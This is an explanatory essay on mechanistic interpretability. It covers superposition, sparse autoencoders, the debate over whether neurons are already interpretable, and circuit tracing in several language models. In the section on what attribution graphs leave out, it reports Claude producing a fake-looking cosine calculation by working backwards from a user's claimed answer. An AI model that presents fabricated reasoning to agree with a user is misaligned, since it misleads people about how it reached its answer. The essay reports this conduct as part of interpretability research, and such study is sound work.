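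x′₁ = max(0, h)

x′₂ = max(0, −h)

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network outputs 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the network outputs 0 and 0.5. Both results are exact, but the outputs are wrong when both features are present. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3, the network outputs 0.3 and 0, and the loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each one is present with probability p, independently of the other, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. A network that used h for x₁ alone would miss x₂ every time it occurred, with an average loss of p/3. The network that shares h makes mistakes only when both are present, and its average loss is p²/3. Sharing therefore doesn't reduce the loss if the features are always present, but cuts it to a twentieth if each is present 5 per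 cent of the time. Sparse features, those absent most of the time, can thus share a dimension with little loss. Most things a text could mention are sparse in this sense.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one has the value 1 and the other two are 0, those two are read as −0.5, and the cut-off turns this into 0. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a few thousand dimensions could hold a very large number of sparse features with only slight interference.

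If language models pack their neurons like this, many different arrangements would work about equally well, and which features share a neuron would be close to random. Reading neurons one at a time would then be a poor way to understand the model. But the toy network is weaker evidence about neurons than this suggests, because its h has no cut-off at zero and so resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer.

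### Separating the features with a second network

Researchers responded to superposition by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features. It takes activations h recorded from the model, rewrites them as a longer list of features f, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = max(0, Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. The loss is the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any one input, so a reader has only a few to look at.

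For the single number h in the toy example, an autoencoder needs just two features, f₁ = max(0, h) and f₂ = max(0, −h), and rebuilds h as f₁ − f₂. It separates x₁ from x₂ whenever only one of the two is present. When x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, h is 0.3, so f₁ = 0.3 and f₂ = 0. The autoencoder rebuilds h perfectly but gets both feature values wrong, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model started from. The penalty also distorts the feature values. If h is 0.8 and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when f₁ is 0.75, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

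The method's early results raised high hopes. In 2023 researchers used it to find a feature for "God" in a language model with 512 neurons. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the disappointment that followed. Teams that analysed the same model got different sets of features. Features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. The one for "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. In practical work such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers who trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights found that the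 usual summary scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has picked up anything the model learned. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

### The case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers in the field misread their own evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron he had helped make famous. He presents this as a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inside of neural networks.

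When he looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, he saw that they share a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a label invented after seeing the cats and the cars will fit both, whether or not it is right. The label gains some support if it also covers images that "cat or car" would leave out. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. It is therefore not a pure V detector, which would treat all V shapes alike.

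Cammarata also withdraws the only circuit that he and Olah had published as an example of superposition. A car detector in one layer of InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons in the next. They thought this stored the car signal temporarily, and that later neurons would recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another such circuit.

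Cammarata's most informative evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because the network was too small, the retrained ones should have been too, since the network was no larger.

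He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a separate neuron for each kind. On the superposition account, they should have combined unrelated things instead. However, he relied on his own judgement of whether a neuron was easy to interpret. Sorting photographs into categories may also need far fewer concepts than predicting text, which would reduce the need for concepts to share neurons.

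Cammarata proposes that the remaining polysemanticity has a different cause, which he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would seem arbitrary to someone who hadn't followed the neuron's training and seen how each step led to the next.

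Knowing half of what a neuron does is no guide to the rest under superposition, but under recursive generalisation the rest is probably related to the known half, so a researcher knows where to look. A description of the neuron still has to list the offshoots, because nobody who had read only the label "detects iy" would predict a response to "do it yourself".

Some neurons seem puzzling only because of the tools used to study them. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes the case of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words there too. In another case, a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things. It was often responding to places where "boat" was about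 to appear, which the software had missed because it checked only the preceding text.

### What the 90 per cent counts

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The 90 per cent figure drew the most attention.

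A pole is the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range. The simple neuron worked out earlier never goes below zero, but the neurons of most recent language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, the gate g and the value u, and multiply them after bending the gate:

activation = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) × u

If g is 4 and u is 0.5, the activation is 1.96. If u is −0.5, it is −1.96. If g is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the same two values of u give −0.04 and 0.04. An open gate therefore lets through a strong signal of either sign. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Inputs that make the activation strongly positive may be unrelated to those that make it strongly negative.

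Counting poles makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to one thing at its positive pole and something unrelated at its negative pole counts as two poles with one job each. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and in many of those the two jobs could differ. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 per cent of poles that nobody understands amount to 65,000 to 131,000.

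Newspapers compared the 90 per cent with a figure of 1.7 per cent from 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI. thezvi warns that the two are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. A neuron counted as interpretable if the predictions were good enough. The 2026 audit instead counted how many main jobs a pole has. A neuron can easily have one main job that people recognise and still respond to individual tokens in ways that a short description doesn't predict.

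Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL allows a better comparison because it uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that he used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons, and estimates that about 70 per cent have just one main meaning.

| Model | Audit | Units counted | What counts as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | neurons | description predicts activations well | 1.7% |
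| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | neurons | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | poles | one main job | about 90% |

Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the jump from 1.7 to 70 per cent. Better tools and a more lenient question both contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did. Most of the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent arose within a single model, so that part can't be due to newer models having cleaner neurons.

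### How loosely "one meaning" can be defined

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too generous. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the essay's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture of a model. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay's claim little more than a hunch.

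Cammarata's essay partly supports Nanda's objection. He says in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends on what the auditor counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. The *Titanic* neuron also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and for the steam engines of the period. An auditor could count the *Titanic*, the other voyages and the engines as three topics or as one, the age of steamships. Cammarata kept the number because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but he says these samples were small.

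He thinks the exact threshold matters little, and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is a fair reply to a dispute about whether the number should be 90 or 75, but it does less to answer the worry that a clever enough person can find a theme in almost any collection of images or texts. As with explanations in general, the remedy is to test whether a description lets someone who has not seen the collection predict what the neuron will do next. An essay of well-chosen examples cannot show how often descriptions pass that test.

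### Testing descriptions on a current model

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published such tests on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and a router sends each token to a few experts.

To test how many activations matter, they kept only the strongest activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In a model with a loss of 2, that would be a rise to 2.058, which would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. This result allows researchers to concentrate on a neuron's strongest responses, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range, where Tigges and colleagues found most of its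 influence.

They then asked what a neuron does instead of what it means. For a given strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later components used it. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. This partly answers Nanda, because two topics that look unrelated to a reader count as one mode if the model handles them in the same way. But someone still has to choose how similar two patterns of cause and effect must be to count as the same mode.

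AI agents next wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and a passage of text, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where its activations are high. Substituting the simulated values for the real ones recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be recovered after ablating the neuron.
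- A model used the description to write new text, and made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens had done.

The writing test is the hardest to pass with a vague label, because the description has to apply to text that isn't already in the corpus. In the detection test, an accuracy of 95 per cent can overstate how well a description identifies the passages in which a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 100 and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of passages of either kind. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, and wrongly pick out 495 of the rest. Only about one in six of its positive predictions would be right, so the description helps someone understand the neuron but would be unreliable as an alarm.

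The simulation score is the closest of the three to the 2023 test. But it measures the effect on the model's predictions rather than the match between real and predicted activations, and it covers only high activations, so it isn't comparable with the 1.7 per cent either.

Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions that a short description can capture. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that this label can depend on what someone counts as a single concept. Their claim is narrower than the title of Cammarata's essay and much better supported. Potts's complaint was about an essay whose language-model audit was preliminary. It applies less well to these measurements, although they come from the same company and from one model.

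### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that fires on several kinds of text may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines both what makes a neuron fire and the vector it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it on 23 November.

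One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It fires in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases its output pushes the model towards the token "John". An auditor who compared only the prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

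Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down or reversed, so a vector that mixed two concepts would add both whenever the neuron fired. The low figure is therefore good evidence that most neurons do not mix concepts in their output. It is weaker evidence about their inputs, because someone who knows that a neuron adds "John" still doesn't know which of the many texts involving a John will activate it.

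They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs' meaning stays roughly constant across most layers, so a researcher does not need a new dictionary for each one. They found that facts are spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, whereas in superposition the neurons that jointly hold a fact need have no visible connection with it. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

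A language model could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. GPT-2 XL shows why the two could differ. Its 307,200 neurons write to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors have to overlap. Each MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so there is less need to share neurons.

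Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separately active parts. It finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas a layer that packed several computations into each neuron should have more parts than neurons. The method might miss some parts, which would weaken this argument. But her view fits the recent findings better than either a fully tangled model or one without any superposition. It would also explain how the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues could be right about the residual stream but misleading about neurons.

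### Larger models need more neurons for each token

The sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model, so they cannot show how sparsity changes with model size. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (28 November 2026), the group inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

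In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same thing happened in every family of dense models, which are models without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
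|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from how the group set the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount and the test is somewhat stricter for them. This is unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise. The increases also differ so much between families partly because the families cover different ranges of size.

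The group also re-examined the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, their procedure keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, rather than 7.8 per cent. If all the active neurons compete on equal terms, 12 per cent are enough to stay within the limit. By this count the neurons are still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

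Neurons in experts may look more selective than they are, because the router decides which tokens each expert sees. If a router sent only French text to one expert, a neuron there that responded to any noun would look like a detector of French nouns. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. The group concludes that much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the grouping. It has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not hold there because the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

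The group measured how many neurons matter for each token but has not yet tested whether people can describe those neurons correctly, so its results do not show that the neurons are hard to read, despite the post's title. It plans a labelling study to check the 90 per cent claim, which so far rests on Cammarata's own preliminary audit. The group also credits work from November 2025 by the research organisation Transluce, which had already shown that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

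Both sides could therefore be right about the effect of size. thezvi quotes Cammarata's argument that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each neuron someone understands constrains the possible explanations of its neighbours. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 4,800 hours to read the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. AI agents could read them much faster, but they would still have to find out which neurons act on which, among some 40 billion possible pairs.

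## How much of a large language model has been causally traced

To explain an answer causally, researchers have to trace how a model's parts act on one another, from the prompt to the next token. They have done this for a few behaviours, starting in 2022 with a model of about 120 million parameters. In larger models they have traced more behaviours, but less completely.

### One sentence pattern in GPT-2 small

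The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. A person could get this right with a simple rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and answer with the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. This OpenAI model from 2019 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

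Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output by patching and found a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads. Some heads in the early layers detect that "John" has appeared before. Heads in the middle layers bring this information to the last token and reduce the attention that later heads, called name movers, pay to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it into the output. Two of the 26 heads make the right answer less likely, and eight are backups that take over the copying when the name movers are ablated.

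The researchers scored the circuit by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over many such sentences, the full model averaged 3.56. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that used unrelated names, and the score fell to about 3.1, 87 per cent of the original. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the full model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", and the circuit gives it about 22 times.

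The 87 per cent measures one contrast, between two names, in one kind of sentence, and ignores all other words. The test left all the MLP layers in place, so it did not measure what they contribute. The score also compares averages, in which errors can cancel. If the model scores 3 and 4 on two sentences and the circuit scores 5 and 1, the averages are 3.5 and 3. The circuit then appears to achieve 86 per cent of the model's score, although it was badly wrong on both sentences.

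The circuit also failed Wang and colleagues' own completeness test, because removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the model very differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that the scores of published circuits, including this one, change considerably with details of the ablation, such as the replacement value and whether the researcher removes whole heads or only the connections between them. The score of 87 per cent therefore partly reflects the researchers' choices, and it has held up less well than the main steps of the account.

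### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

A year later, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tried the same methods on a model with more than 500 times as many parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studies how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with one of the letters A to D. They examined only how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, not how it identifies the correct answer.

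The methods still worked at this size. Lieberum and colleagues identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that directly affect which letter the model chooses. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. For ordinary questions, the researchers could compress the information these heads use into far fewer dimensions without losing performance. Part of that information seemed to represent an option's position in the list, such as first or third.

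That explanation held only partly when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters. Position in the list then accounted for only some of what the heads did, and the researchers could not say what else the heads were using. An account that had captured how the heads pick out an option should not have depended on the letters. A larger omission is that the study did not set out to explain how the model determines which answer is right, which is the hard part of a multiple-choice question.

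### How an attribution graph works

Both teams put a great deal of work into a single behaviour. Anthropic has since automated much of the tracing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the company's method to about ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model. Anthropic has not published the model's size.

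The researchers first train a replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs rather than rebuild a layer's activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and any later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

This replacement is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on a smaller, 18-layer model. The largest replacement, running by itself, chose the same next token as the original model about half the time.

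To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version as an "error node". They also copy the attention patterns, which set how much each head reads from each earlier token, from the original model's run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The error nodes would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was, so this agreement is not evidence that the features are right.

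With the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed, a feature's total input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is the activation of the source multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives these inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Connection | Contribution |
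|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| "say a capital" feature | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| "Dallas" feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Error nodes | | | 2 |
| Total | | | 10 |

Here the features account for 80 per cent of the input, and nobody knows what the other 20 per cent represents. Repeating this calculation for every active feature gives the attribution graph, a network of arrows leading from the prompt to the output. A full graph is too complicated to read, so software removes the features and arrows that contribute little. The researchers then group by hand the features with related meanings and label the groups.

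### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin".

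The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by pushing its activations below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

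The swap test is more demanding. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones from the Oakland run. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained Dallas. The result shows that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, which later parts use to find the capital.

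Even so, the two-step account is incomplete. The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the longer route. Other swaps also changed the answer, but when the substitute was not a US state, the researchers sometimes had to activate its features more strongly. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

The method also guaranteed some of the agreement between graph and experiment. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so direct effects up to that layer cannot contradict the graph, although effects in later layers can. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring effects, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

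### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper presents successes from that quarter. They call these a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the poems they examined, they found features for a rhyme that the model had chosen in advance. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the rhyming word.

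The error nodes show how much is missing on a given prompt. The fixed attention patterns are a more serious omission, because a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head read from that token. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation of the cosine, but the graph showed it working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The graph didn't show why Claude attended to the user's answer, which is what someone worried about this behaviour would most want to know.

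*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a later method that addresses part of this. A head computes its attention score by multiplying information from the token that is reading by information from the token it reads from. If each side is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and a researcher can see which pairs raised it. This adds complexity, because 20 active features on each side make 400 pairs for one head and two tokens.

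### Circuits made of neurons

The error nodes come from using a second network, so one way to avoid them is to trace the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published by the nonprofit Transluce in November 2025, used gradients, the rates of change that drive training, to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an answer. In sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject, about a hundred neurons were enough to control which form of the verb Llama-3.1-8B produced. That is about one in 4,600 of the model's 458,752 neurons.

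They also returned to the question about cities and capitals, and found that small groups of neurons carried out steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. Finding the same intermediate step in another company's model, with a different method, makes it less likely that the step was an artifact of Anthropic's transcoder.

According to inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss nearly unchanged, far more than a hundred neurons per behaviour. Most of the difference arises because the two figures measure different things. Controlling a choice between "is" and "are" requires only the neurons that distinguish the two, whereas keeping the loss low requires every neuron that helps make either word likely at all or determines any other detail of the prediction.

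| Work | Model | What the researchers traced | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 small | one sentence pattern | ablate all other heads |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2023 | Chinchilla | choosing the letter of a known answer | patching, compressed heads, random labels |
| Lindsey and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about ten kinds of behaviour, a few prompts each | suppress or swap features |
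| Transluce, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | verb agreement, state capitals and a few other tasks | ablate or change neurons |
| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | causes and effects of single neurons | predict and simulate firing |

Tigges and colleagues cover far more of their model than the other studies do of theirs, but they do not follow a whole chain from prompt to answer.

### What a percentage would measure

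People often ask what fraction of a language model anyone understands. The answer depends on what they count.

Counting labelled neurons gives the highest figures, such as Cammarata's 90 per cent for the neuron poles of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata, as quoted by thezvi, reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only its most important parts. Neel Nanda worries that labelling individual neurons misses what they do in combination. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

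Counting explained behaviours is closer to what most people mean by understanding, but nobody has a list of behaviours to count. Naming the capital of the state that contains a given city could count as one behaviour or fifty. Lindsey and colleagues gained insight for a quarter of their prompts, but they chose those prompts rather than sampling them from ordinary use, so the figure doesn't measure how much of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does has been explained. Explaining most of a graph can also leave the behaviour unexplained. They note that many active features do something obvious, such as representing that a prompt is about numbers, and that these features don't show how the model produced the right number.

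The third measure avoids having to define a behaviour. A researcher replaces part of the model with the proposed explanation, runs it on ordinary text and records how much the loss rises. The usual score is

loss recovered = (loss with the part ablated − loss with the explanation) / (loss with the part ablated − original loss)

If the original loss is 2, ablation raises it to 6, and the explanation brings it back to 2.2, the explanation has recovered 3.8 out of 4, or 95 per cent.

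That sounds almost complete, but small differences in loss are expensive. The paper that introduced Chinchilla in 2022 fitted a formula to the losses of hundreds of models. When developers divide their computing power well between model size and data, it implies that

loss = 1.69 + k / C^0.154

where C is the amount of computation in training and k is a constant. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove. To go from a loss of 2 to one of 2.2, the removable part rises from 0.31 to 0.51, which corresponds to a model trained with

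(0.31 / 0.51)^6.5 ≈ 0.04

of the original computation. So a replacement that recovers 95 per cent of the loss performs like a model that received 4 per cent of the training.

| Loss with the explanation | Loss recovered | Equivalent training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.02 | 99.5% | 67% |
| 2.2 | 95% | 4% |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.5% |

These conversions depend heavily on the constant. A re-analysis by Epoch AI put it at about 1.82 and changed the exponent, which would reduce the 4 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The conversions are also crude, because a damaged large model and an intact small one with the same loss can make different mistakes.

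OpenAI has done this conversion for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024. When they substituted its output for the real activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's training computation. They replaced the activations at only one layer, so this result excludes the errors that replacing other layers would add. The 10 per cent also does not measure how much of GPT-4 people understood, because the autoencoder's output includes features that nobody can interpret.

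An attribution graph can't be scored this way with its error nodes included, because they restore the original loss exactly. The replacement model can be scored without the error nodes, but the score covers only the MLP layers.

### Less than 0.01 per cent

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gave a much lower figure in the argument over Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top-tier models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. The summary includes no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as an expert's order-of-magnitude judgement.

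In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, Hilton (2026) asks what it would mean to understand a frontier model completely. As a practical step towards that, he proposes estimating a model's loss from its weights at least as well as sampling could. This kind of standard has not been met for ARC's 432-parameter network.

Language models are much further from meeting this standard. Suppose the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2.5. Running the model on 10,000 tokens then gives its average loss to within about 0.025, and an estimate from the weights would have to be as accurate with the same amount of computation. It would also need a mathematical description of the text the model is likely to receive. Hilton's small networks take random numbers as input, which are easy to describe, but nobody has such a description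 of English. The fraction understood is therefore undefined on this measure, because there is no estimate to score.

Hilton's estimate of 0.01 per cent makes more sense as a share of everything a model has learned. The lower of the storage estimates from small models is 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, and 0.01 per cent of that is 200 million bits. English prose carries roughly one bit of information per character, so an account containing that much information would fill about 400 books of half a million characters each. Nobody has published a tested account of one frontier model's mechanisms that is close to this length, so the estimate looks reasonable and may be too high.

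The percentage would be higher if neuron labels counted. AI agents could fairly cheaply write a 100-character description of each of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million neuron poles. Together these descriptions would contain about 330 million bits, or 0.5 per cent of the model's capacity on the same assumptions, which is 50 times Hilton's figure. Hilton and Cammarata can therefore agree about the evidence and still give very different percentages, because Cammarata would treat a list of what neurons respond to as most of the explanation, while Hilton would treat it as barely a start. Hilton's view is closer to the truth for causal explanation, since the labels do not specify how the neurons act on one another.

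### From one token to an hour's work

An attribution graph explains one token, given all the text before it. A long answer may contain 2,000 tokens, and an AI agent working on a programming task may write many times that. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a full trace would need a separate graph for each token.

Software could produce thousands of these graphs, but explaining a long output with them is harder. A graph for token 1,500 takes the earlier text as given, even though much of what the model did at that token depends on text it wrote earlier. If the model abandoned one approach to a problem at token 300, the later graphs would show how it carried out the new approach but not why it switched. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model drew on some parts of the earlier text rather than others. In a long piece of work,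 that choice is a larger part of what needs explaining, because attention is how the model uses its own earlier writing.

Small errors also build up. Suppose an explanation predicts the model's choice of token correctly 99 per cent of the time, far better than the replacement for the 18-layer model. It would predict 100 tokens in a row without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, and 2,000 about twice in a billion attempts. Most mistakes would be harmless, such as "large" for "big". But a different word can change the rest of the text, and the explanation doesn't show in advance which words will.

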